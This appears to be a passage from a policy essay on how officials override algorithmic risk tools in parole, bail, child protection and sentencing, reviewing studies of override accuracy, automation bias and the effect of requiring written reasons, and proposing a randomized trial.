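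Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, tried to measure the effect of overrides. They studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. A tool had scored each person from 1 to 10, and recommended standard supervision for scores up to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8 and specialised supervision above that. They selected 8,352 people with scores close to a boundary between levels, and relied on parole officers being assigned at random, which would mean that similar people got stricter or more lenient officers by chance.

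The researchers concluded that officers reduced reoffending when they raised a person's level, but that lowering it had no significant effect. Over three years, police arrested 55 per cent of the people whose level was raised, 62 per cent of those for whom officers followed the tool and 63 per cent of those whose level was lowered.

In both Georgia and the federal system, when officers raised people's supervision level, those people were arrested less often than others. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a sign that officers predicted poorly, while Assamidanov and Powell, who studied Georgia, treat it as the benefit of closer supervision. Random assignment gives Assamidanov and Powell better grounds for their reading, if the assignment really was random, though Powell works for the Georgia department that supplied the data. But closer supervision might reduce offending by almost anyone, so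 the lower arrest rate doesn't show that officers chose the right people. To show that, a study would need to find that the people officers picked benefited more than people picked at random.

The result for lenient overrides suggests that officers saved supervision time without increasing crime. But there were only 941 such cases, and failing to find a significant increase doesn't rule one out.

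### Allegheny County's wrong scores

The best evidence that officials can catch a tool's errors comes from a software fault. After Allegheny County introduced its child-protection tool in August 2016, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the tool missed parts of some families' histories. The tool showed call workers a score from 1 to 20, and the fault sometimes made that score too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues later compared the workers' decisions with both the score on the screen and the score the tool should have shown.

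Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent for investigation almost 60 per cent of those whose score was too low, compared with around 30 per cent of the others. The investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because the county then accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other families in that range.

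Nobody had to approve these extra investigations, because the county required a countersignature only to close a call that the tool had flagged for a high risk of removal from home. The county still closed 34 per cent of flagged calls, and 43 per cent of calls flagged only because of the fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the fault again in a later paper, using 23,626 calls from before and after the tool's introduction. After adjusting for the month, the call worker and the type of allegation, they again found that, among families with the same correct score, workers were more likely to investigate those whose displayed score was too low than those whose score was displayed correctly.

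The fault did not affect scores at random, however. Families whose scores were too low seem to have been at higher risk than even their correct scores indicated, so workers may have responded to obvious danger without suspecting an error. Either way, they did not simply follow the scores they were shown.

The later paper deals with the selective-labels problem by analysing outcomes only for calls that workers sent for investigation, without making assumptions about the rest. It can therefore show that many extra investigations were justified, but not that the calls workers closed were safe to close.

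The paper also suggests a risk in requiring approval for overrides. Workers needed approval to override a flag, and they were more likely to investigate a call with a mistaken flag than a similar call without one. Those investigations less often led to services. This would be automation bias, but there were only 41 such calls, too few for a firm conclusion. The finding is compatible with the earlier result, since workers may have resisted mistaken flags more than correct ones and still followed some of them. The clearest successes came from overrides that needed no approval.

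The contrast with the bail judges is smaller than it looks, because the two groups faced different tasks. The judges were overriding a tool that worked as designed. The call workers' tool was missing information, much of which they could look up in the county's records. The Allegheny papers examine how the workers responded to wrong scores, not whether they could improve on correct ones. The same person could be good at spotting a family history that is missing from the tool's data and bad at deciding how much weight to give a history that was correctly included.

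De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human errors. For violent offences, the judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly low but discount those that were mistakenly high. People may therefore be better at catching errors in one direction than in the other.

Overrides can also affect how the burden of an agency's decisions is shared between racial groups. If workers in Allegheny had followed the tool every time and investigated the same overall share of calls, they would have investigated 66 per cent of calls involving Black children and 51 per cent of other calls. They actually investigated 62 and 53 per cent, so the gap was nine points instead of 15.

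### What good overriders do differently

Angelova and colleagues divided the bail judges into a group likely to do worse than the tool and a group with a better chance of beating it. The two groups overrode the tool about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and records. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict which group a judge was in. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

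Judges' results in the first half of the cases predicted their results in the second half, so the better judges were not just lucky. But most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. The judges averaged about 610 cases each, more than many officials could provide for such a test.

The difference between the groups seems to have come from private information, meaning facts available to the judge but not to the tool. The researchers built a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the facts that the tool used. The better judges outperformed this model of their own decisions, so the other information they considered was helping, while the weaker judges did worse than the model, so what they added was mostly noise. In a survey about setting money bail, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial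 resources, and the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race.

Access to information probably helped in Allegheny too, where call workers could hear the caller and search the county's records. Many had also learned the job before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether people trained afterwards would do as well. Experience of working without the tool is more specific than years of service, and an agency could preserve it by having new staff practise on files with the score hidden.

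None of these studies tested whether regular feedback improves overrides. The bail study does suggest that a single dramatic case does not improve judges' decisions. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges detained many more low-risk people, but misconduct did not detectably fall. Public pressure had a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

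This may be partly why experience didn't help. A judge who spends 20 years on bail cases will hear about many spectacular failures, but may never see how often people with a given score come to court. Feedback would probably need to show officials those rates, along with the results of their own decisions.

### Whether a written reason could reveal a good override

Federal probation officers' written reasons give some idea of what a reviewer could learn. In *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten (2016) used software to sort the justifications for 3,121 discretionary overrides. In 45 per cent of them, the officer had actually cited one of the policy grounds, such as a sex offence. The most common reasons in the rest are listed below (an officer could give more than one).

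| Reason for the override | Share | Already in the tool's score? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug or alcohol problems | 35% | Yes |
| Failure to comply with conditions | 17% | Yes |
| Electronic or other location monitoring | 13% | No |
| Employment | 12% | Yes |
| Criminal history | 11% | Yes |
| Fines and other payments | 10% | No |

Most of these reasons repeat factors the tool had already counted. The researchers suspect that monitoring and payments had more to do with officers' workload than with the risk of a new crime. The rules required a supervisor to approve every one of these overrides, and the supervisor could have noticed both problems that day, without waiting two years for arrest records.

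An officer who cites a factor already in the score may be adding information rather than double counting. The tool's data may include a man's drug problem but not his relapse last week. The reasons "drug problem" and "positive test on Monday, after eight clean months" would fall into the same row of the table, but only the second gives a reviewer grounds to think that the officer had information the tool lacked.

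Even a specific new fact can be a bad reason for an override. The weaker bail judges gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which the tool left out and which did little to predict misconduct. If Marsh wrote "Lives in another state, confirmed with his landlord", her reason would be true and easy to check but of little use, and her supervisor couldn't tell this from one file. The agency could test the belief behind her override by checking whether, among released people with the same score, those from other states missed court more often. The selective-labels problem would make this an imperfect test, since officers might have released only the safest out-of-state defendants.

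Officials will leave some bad reasons off the form. A judge might admit in a survey to giving weight to race, but would be very unlikely to say so in a signed explanation that a defendant's lawyer could read.

Written reasons may be most useful for finding faults in the tool. Allegheny's call workers saw only the final score, so they couldn't know that the software had wrongly counted part of the family's history as zero. But a worker could have written, "Three earlier investigations in county records, score of 4 looks too low." A few dozen notes like that would have given the county a good reason to check its database queries. The countersignature rule would not have produced these notes, because these overrides needed no approval.

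## Does having to write reasons change decisions?

A duty to write reasons can change how often officials override the tool, how well they decide and how well they can explain a decision afterwards. A change in one need not change the others. Suppose the duty reduces overrides in Marsh's agency from 150 a month to 100, and half of the 50 prevented overrides would have been right. If wrongly overriding the tool is as bad as wrongly following it, the agency's decisions are no better or worse overall, but defendants' lawyers now have written reasons for 100 overrides a month to check. Most of the evidence from real courts is about how often judges follow a tool, which is the easiest of the three to measure.

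### Kentucky's written orders

Kentucky's 2011 bail reform, House Bill 463, introduced recommendations based on a risk score and required judges to write down their reasons for denying release in some cases. Those written reasons were not for departing from the score, so the reform is not a natural test of whether having to explain departures changes decisions.

The section of the Kentucky Revised Statutes titled *Pretrial release and bail options* (2011) required judges to release defendants who posed a low risk of fleeing, missing trial or harming others, without asking for money in advance. Judges had to release moderate-risk defendants on the same terms, but also had to consider extra conditions such as GPS monitoring. The section required a written order only when a judge refused to release someone through bail credit, which took $100 off the bail for each day in jail. A defendant with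 bail of $1,000 would normally get out after ten days, and a judge who wanted to keep him longer had to document why.

A similar duty covered drug charges that usually lead to probation. The Kentucky Revised Statutes' *Pretrial release of defendant charged with offense for which conviction may result* (2011) required judges to release these defendants without money bail unless they were likely to flee or were a danger to themselves or others. A judge who refused had to explain why in a written order. In both sections, the duty protected a legal presumption of release and applied whatever the tool had recommended. The general release section, *Pretrial release and bail options of verified and eligible defendant*, did not mention the tool until the legislature amended it in 2012. The amendment told courts to consider the risk assessment, but the written order remained tied to bail credit.

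The wording also gave judges an easy way around the presumption. Release depended on the judge's own finding about the defendant's risk, not on the tool's score. If the tool rated a man as low-risk and the judge thought he would flee, she could find that his risk was high. The general section then required neither his release nor an explanation of why she disagreed with the tool.

Judges did have to give some reason in practice. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how a pretrial officer, who is a court employee, telephoned the judge with the details of each case. The judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason of a few words, such as "flight risk". A duty to explain could hardly require less, and such a short reason gives a defendant's lawyer almost nothing to contest.

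In February 2015 a state representative, Brent Yonts, tried to strengthen the requirement that judges give written reasons. The Kentucky General Assembly's *AN ACT relating to pretrial release* (2015) would have required a judge to have clear and convincing evidence before finding that a defendant was a flight risk or a danger, and to put the finding in writing with reasons "specific to the defendant". The bill would have added the same phrase to the rules on drug charges and bail credit. This suggests that Yonts thought judges were giving reasons that could apply to any defendant. The bill would also have stopped judges from easily avoiding the presumption by finding a risk without justifying it.

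Even so, the bill would not have created a duty to explain overrides. A judge who found a defendant dangerous would have had to give reasons whether or not the tool agreed, much as New Jersey judges must when they order detention. The bill also did not pass. The Kentucky General Assembly's *House Bill 284* (2015) page shows that it reached the House Judiciary Committee on 5 February, the day after its introduction, and lists no later action. LegiScan, a website that tracks bills, lists it as having ended with the session.

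### What Kentucky's judges did

The economists Stevenson and Doleac (2018) examined the reform in a brief for the American Constitution Society, a legal organisation. If judges had followed every recommendation, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points. It actually rose by four, from 63 to 67 per cent, and within a couple of years it was below its pre-reform level.

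Judges also varied widely. The median judge released only 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, and so overrode the recommendation about two-thirds of the time. Some judges released more than 70 per cent this way, and others almost none. All of them worked under the same statute, so the duty to give a reason did not make judges behave alike.

Stevenson and Doleac think judges' incentives explain much of this. Kentucky elects its judges, and voters are more likely to punish a judge for releasing someone who commits a crime than for jailing someone harmless. One judge made a similar point in 2019, telling state legislators that judges wanted discretion because they had obligations to their voters and the community, according to The Advocate-Messenger's *Judges* (2019). She also objected that the newer tool in use by then ignored drug use and whether the defendant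 was already on probation. Either omission would be a useful reason to give for an override, but a judge who says only "flight risk" on the phone doesn't report it to anyone who could change the tool.

The number of overrides also depended on how far the legislature wanted judges to depart from their existing practice. In Albright's data, about 90 per cent of cases were in the low or moderate groups and so received a lenient recommendation, but judges had previously granted bail without money in only 32 per cent. The tool scored defendants from 0 to 24, and the lenient recommendation applied to scores below 14. A cut-off of 4 would have matched judges' earlier decisions. A judge could therefore fully accept the tool's ranking of defendants and still override its recommendations most of the time because she disagreed with the legislature's cut-off.

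### Recommendations as cover

Albright studied the same reform more closely and found that the recommendations changed judges' decisions a good deal. Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail*. In June 2011, the state began adding a recommendation against money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk defendants had no recommendation, and the method of calculating the score stayed the same until mid-2013.

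The high-risk cases therefore served as a comparison group. Among about 131,000 first bail decisions, lenient bail (release without a demand for money) increased by about 50 per cent for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the change for high-risk ones. Not all of this came from the recommendation, because the reform also made it compulsory to tell judges the risk level, which had been optional. Albright separated the two in three steps:

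1. Look at the boundary between 5 and 6 points. The risk level changes there from low to moderate, but the recommendation stays the same, so any jump in judges' decisions at that point comes from the level.
2. Compare the jump before and after the reform. The result suggests that judges had already been using the level in about 80 per cent of cases.
3. Allow for the remaining cases, in which the level was new information. For defendants near the boundary with high risk, this leaves an increase in lenient bail of 30 to 40 per cent that the recommendation itself produced.

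Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors. Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points for them too, even though a judge hardly needs a score to see that they are low-risk.

This is compatible with the small rise in releases that Stevenson and Doleac found. A 50 per cent increase in lenient bail from a base of about a third would be roughly 16 percentage points, but many defendants who got lenient bail would otherwise have paid for their release. The reform also told police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. That kept some of the people whom judges release most readily out of jail, which would make the rise in releases look smaller in a simple before-and-after comparison. Albright excluded those offences.

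Albright argues that a recommendation mattered to judges who already knew the risk level because it protected them from blame. If a judge releases someone who is then arrested again, she can point out that she followed the legislature's recommendation. Suppose, as a made-up example, that asking for money leaves a defendant in jail half the time, and that the judge counts a stay in jail as a loss of 4. Asking for money then has an expected loss of 2. If she counts the blame for a release that goes wrong as a loss of 20, she will release a defendant only if the risk is below 10 per cent (2/20). If the recommendation reduces that loss to 12, she will accept a risk of up to about 17 per cent (2/12), although her opinion of the defendant hasn't changed.

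Officials can also become less lenient when an algorithm's recommendation doesn't protect them from blame. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. The calls came partly because the bail didn't fit the risk assessment. Albright also discusses a study by Hausman of US immigration detention, where release rates fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their tool, though they changed its predictions at the same time.

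The evidence that recommendations give judges cover is indirect, however. Albright shows that judges changed their decisions without needing new information about risk. Concern for their reputations is a plausible reason, but they may also have felt that they ought to do what the legislature wanted. Judges also had to start giving a reason for harshness in the same month that the recommendation made leniency safer. Both changes would increase lenient bail, so the 30 to 40 per cent could include some effect of having to give a reason, even in a few words by phone.

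The study measures what judges ordered, but not whether they ordered it for the right people. An early presentation of the research gives some cause for concern, since Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Judges could have given "flight risk" as the reason for defendants of either race.

### Virginia's diversion scores

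In 2002 Virginia adopted a sentencing tool meant to pick out the 25 per cent of non-violent offenders with the lowest risk, so that judges could divert them from prison or jail. It covered drug, theft and fraud cases in which the sentencing guidelines recommended prison or jail. Diversion could mean probation, a community programme or, for someone bound for prison, a shorter time in jail.

Stevenson and Doleac found almost no change overall. Judges diverted 34 per cent of eligible offenders before the tool went statewide and 33 per cent afterwards, while the share who went to prison or jail moved from 81 to 82 per cent. The median judge diverted about 40 per cent of the offenders the tool recommended for diversion. The strictest judges diverted around 20 per cent of them and the most lenient almost 70. Some judges may have wanted to divert more people but lacked local programmes to send them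 to, although diversion was also low in many of the most populous counties.

Virginia requires judges to file a written explanation when they sentence someone above or below the guideline range, though a defendant can't appeal on the ground that the judge failed to do so. But the state's sentencing commission counts a judge as complying with the guidelines if she rejects a diversion recommendation and gives an ordinary sentence within the range. She doesn't have to explain that override. The commission also counts her as complying if she accepts the recommendation and gives the lighter sentence, which she would otherwise have had to explain.

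So the tool made it less work to be lenient to low-risk offenders. If the work of explaining had stopped judges from diverting people, diversion should have become more common, but overall it did not. This is only weak evidence that the writing mattered little, because the total includes offenders whom the tool did not recommend for diversion. Judges may have become stricter with them and more lenient with the rest.

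Neither Kentucky nor Virginia shows the effect of requiring written reasons for overrides. Kentucky required written orders for something other than overrides, and it introduced spoken reasons at the same time as the recommendations. Virginia already required written reasons before it introduced the tool, and the requirement did not apply to judges who refused to divert someone.

New Jersey does require judges to explain departures from the recommendation, and its jail populations fell sharply. But Stevenson and Doleac point out another difference, which is that New Jersey's governor appoints its judges, and both governors in office around the time of the reform supported it. Three states with this many differences between them are too few to show whether the explanations had a large effect or none.

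### Experiments on having to answer for a decision

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports an experiment in which volunteers did simulated flight tasks while a computer monitored the instruments for them. The computer sometimes missed a problem and sometimes gave a wrong instruction. The researchers held some volunteers accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, others for something narrower such as their speed, and others for nothing. Those accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias.

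Those volunteers also had to answer for agreeing with the computer, so the result supports requiring reasons for both accepting and rejecting a recommendation more than requiring them only for rejecting one. What the agency asks about also matters. If Marsh's supervisor mainly asks why her files are late, she is in the same position as the volunteers who had to answer for their speed.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the wider research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that having to justify oneself improves thinking only under fairly specific conditions. People think most carefully when they know before deciding that they will have to answer to a well-informed audience whose opinion they don't know and which cares about both accuracy and how they reached the decision. If they know what the audience wants, they tend to move towards it. They tend to defend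 what they have already done if they learn only after committing themselves that they will have to justify it.

A duty to explain only rejections meets two of these conditions poorly. An officer can guess what her agency wants, because the agency chose the tool and questions her only when she disagrees with it. And if the reason field opens after she has pressed "detain", she has already committed herself. The trial judge in C.W. was in an even worse position, because the decision was under appeal when the judge had to write reasons for it. An agency could improve the timing by asking the officer, before the decision buttons become active, what she has checked.

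Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish between answering for how one decided and answering for how things turned out. Suppose Marsh releases a man after reading his file and making two telephone calls, and the man misses court. Her supervisor will think she did well if he judges her process, but will think she made a mistake if he judges the outcome. In the second case, she may prefer the tool's answer next time because others will share the blame. In the research Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, answering for the process tended to improve people's judgment, while answering for the outcome could make them persist with a failing course of action.

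Some of the studies in the review also found that people who had to justify themselves gave more weight to irrelevant details, perhaps because they were trying to take everything into account. An officer who needs a reason to write in the box could do the same, for example by relying on the out-of-state address that misled the weaker bail judges.

More recent experiments with AI advice support the assumption that people weigh effort against reward. In the five studies reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 people had to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers just as often with or without an explanation from the AI. In harder mazes, where checking an explanation took much less work than solving the maze, they accepted fewer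 wrong answers when the AI explained its answer. In a study with 114 people, a larger payment for the right answer also made participants less likely to accept a wrong one.

The explanations in these studies came from the AI, so the results don't show what happens when people write reasons themselves. They do suggest that an agency can reduce careless agreement by making the tool's advice easier to check. Marsh could more easily spot a wrong score if the screen listed the convictions behind it and linked to each court record.

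Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe earlier work on "cognitive forcing", or making people stop and think, for instance by delaying the AI's explanation. It led participants to accept less of the AI's wrong advice, but also less of its correct advice. A two-sided duty might have the same mixed effect, since it makes officials stop and think in every case. It would reduce automation bias, but an office that already overrides too often could start overriding even more.

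### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model mathematically why people follow advice they doubt. In their model, a recommendation informs the official and also becomes a reference point. A mistake feels worse if she made it by going against the recommendation, perhaps because it could lead to an audit or a public row, or because people dislike losses measured against what they regard as normal.

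In Marsh's terms, detention is the safe choice and release the risky one. She can make two mistakes:

- detaining someone who would have stayed out of trouble, with a loss of D
- releasing someone who gets into trouble, with a loss of L.

Without a recommendation, she should detain when the probability of trouble is above D/(D + L). If both losses are 10, that is 0.5. Now add an extra loss, X, for any mistake made against the recommendation. If the tool recommends detention, she releases only when the probability of trouble is at most D/(D + L + X). If it recommends release, she detains only when the probability is above (D + X)/(D + L + X). With X at 5, the two thresholds are 0.4 and 0.6. When the probability is between them, she does whatever the tool recommends. (The probability here already takes account of what the recommendation tells her about the defendant.)

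McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a larger X makes people follow the recommendation more often and makes decisions worse on average, because officials make less use of information the tool lacks. Their example lets us calculate how much worse. Each defendant has two numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The tool uses one number and Marsh sees the other, and the defendant gets into trouble if they add up to 1 or more. The tool recommends detention if its number is above 0.5.

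Suppose Marsh's number for a man is 0.2 and the tool recommends detention. The tool's number must then be between 0.5 and 1. He will get into trouble only if it is at least 0.8, so the probability that he will is 40 per cent. If Marsh expected no extra blame, she would release him. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases if D and L are both 10 and she expects extra blame only for a wrong release against the tool's advice.

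| Extra blame (X) | Releases against the tool's advice | Mistakes in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 125 | 125 |
| 5 | 100 | 127.5 |
| 30 | 50 | 147.5 |

The tool alone would make 250 mistakes, so Marsh improves on it a lot. A little extra blame deters a fifth of these overrides but does hardly any harm, because in those 25 cases she was only slightly more likely than the tool to be right. Six times as much blame causes nine times as many additional mistakes, because it also deters overrides that she had good grounds for. Counting only overrides would miss this difference.

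McLaughlin and Spiess do not include a written reason in their model, but a signed explanation is the kind of thing an auditor or journalist would look for after a mistake. If a one-sided duty increases X, the model predicts fewer overrides, starting with those officials are least sure about. An official who is certain that the tool is wrong should still override it, because she expects no mistake and therefore no blame. The earlier calculation of the override threshold, based on effort, gives a different prediction. She has to write the reason even when she is certain, so enough effort could stop her from overriding even in a clear broken-leg case.

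The duty could also lower X. If Marsh's supervisor defends officers whose reasons were sound when written, a good reason would protect Marsh after a bad outcome, and she might override more often than she would without the duty. The model doesn't show whether the duty is more likely to raise or lower X, because that depends on how people read the reasons.

It also assumes that officials weigh the evidence correctly. The bail judges who did worse than the tool evidently did not, and extra blame might prevent more mistakes than it causes among officials like them.

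A two-sided duty that adds the same blame to wrong agreements as to wrong rejections puts the threshold back at 0.5 when both losses are equal, as in the earlier calculation, but it distorts the threshold when one mistake is much worse than the other. In the child-protection example, missing a child in danger was four times as bad as an unnecessary visit, so a worker should visit when the probability of danger is above 0.2. If the losses are 20 and 5, and the duty adds blame of 5 to each, she visits only when the probability is above about 0.29 (10/35). Equal blame makes the two mistakes feel more alike than they are, so an agency that adopts a two-sided duty should not criticise both equally.

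McLaughlin and Spiess suggest changing the tool instead. If officials are too reluctant to reject one recommendation, the tool can make that recommendation less often. It can also make no recommendation when its prediction is uncertain. Marsh would then have no override to explain and would have to decide for herself. The agency would lose some information from the tool, but in the cases where that information was least useful.

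### The missing experiment

Green calls for a direct test of written override reasons. Such a test would randomly assign cases to three groups, in which officials would have to explain no decisions, only overrides, or both overrides and acceptances. Researchers would then check whether each decision was right.

Benefit claims would suit this experiment better than pretrial detention, where nobody learns what a detained person would have done if released. Suppose a tool recommends paying each claim or holding it back, and an official decides. When she opens a file, the software picks one of the three rules at random and shows her which one applies before she reads the claim. Auditors later check every claim in the experiment, including those the officials paid, without knowing which rule applied.

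Detecting a change in accuracy takes far more cases than detecting a change in the number of overrides. The agency would need about 700 claims under each rule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in overrides from 15 to 10 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It would need about 6,000 under each rule to have the same chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent. An office that handles 1,000 claims a month could finish the smaller trial in just over two months, but the larger one would take a year and a half and require 18,000 audits.

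The agency could save money by first testing the rules on old claims whose correct answers it already knows. It could plant errors in the tool's recommendations, like those a software fault caused in Allegheny County, and put the decisive fact somewhere in the file. This would show whether officials still act on such a fact when they have to explain in writing why they reject the recommendation. But the officials would know that no claimant was waiting for the money, so the agency would still need to try the rules on real claims.

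To measure how well officials can explain their decisions, the agency could pick the same number of decisions from each group a month later, ask the officials to explain them using whatever records they have, and check the facts they give against the file. Counting the notes would not be enough, because officials who must explain only rejections would have none for the recommendations they accepted, and officials with no duty to write reasons would have none at all.

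Assigning rules case by case lets the agency compare the same official's decisions under different rules, but habits may carry over from one case to the next. An official who has just written three reasons for agreeing may read the next file more carefully even if it requires no written reasons. Giving each official one rule for several months would avoid most of this carryover, but it would require many more officials.

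The trial should also last long enough for people to get used to the tool. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. A duty to give reasons may keep officials alert in the first fortnight but become a formality by the sixth month, so the agency would need to compare the two periods.

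One addition would show whether overrides fall because writing reasons takes effort or because officials fear blame. In half of the cases under the one-sided duty, a supervisor would read the reason and could ask about it. In the other half, the software would store the reason and officials would know that no supervisor would read it. If overrides fell equally in both halves, the effort of writing would be enough to explain the fall. If they fell only where a supervisor read the reasons, the agency should look at what the supervisor does with them before it changes the form.
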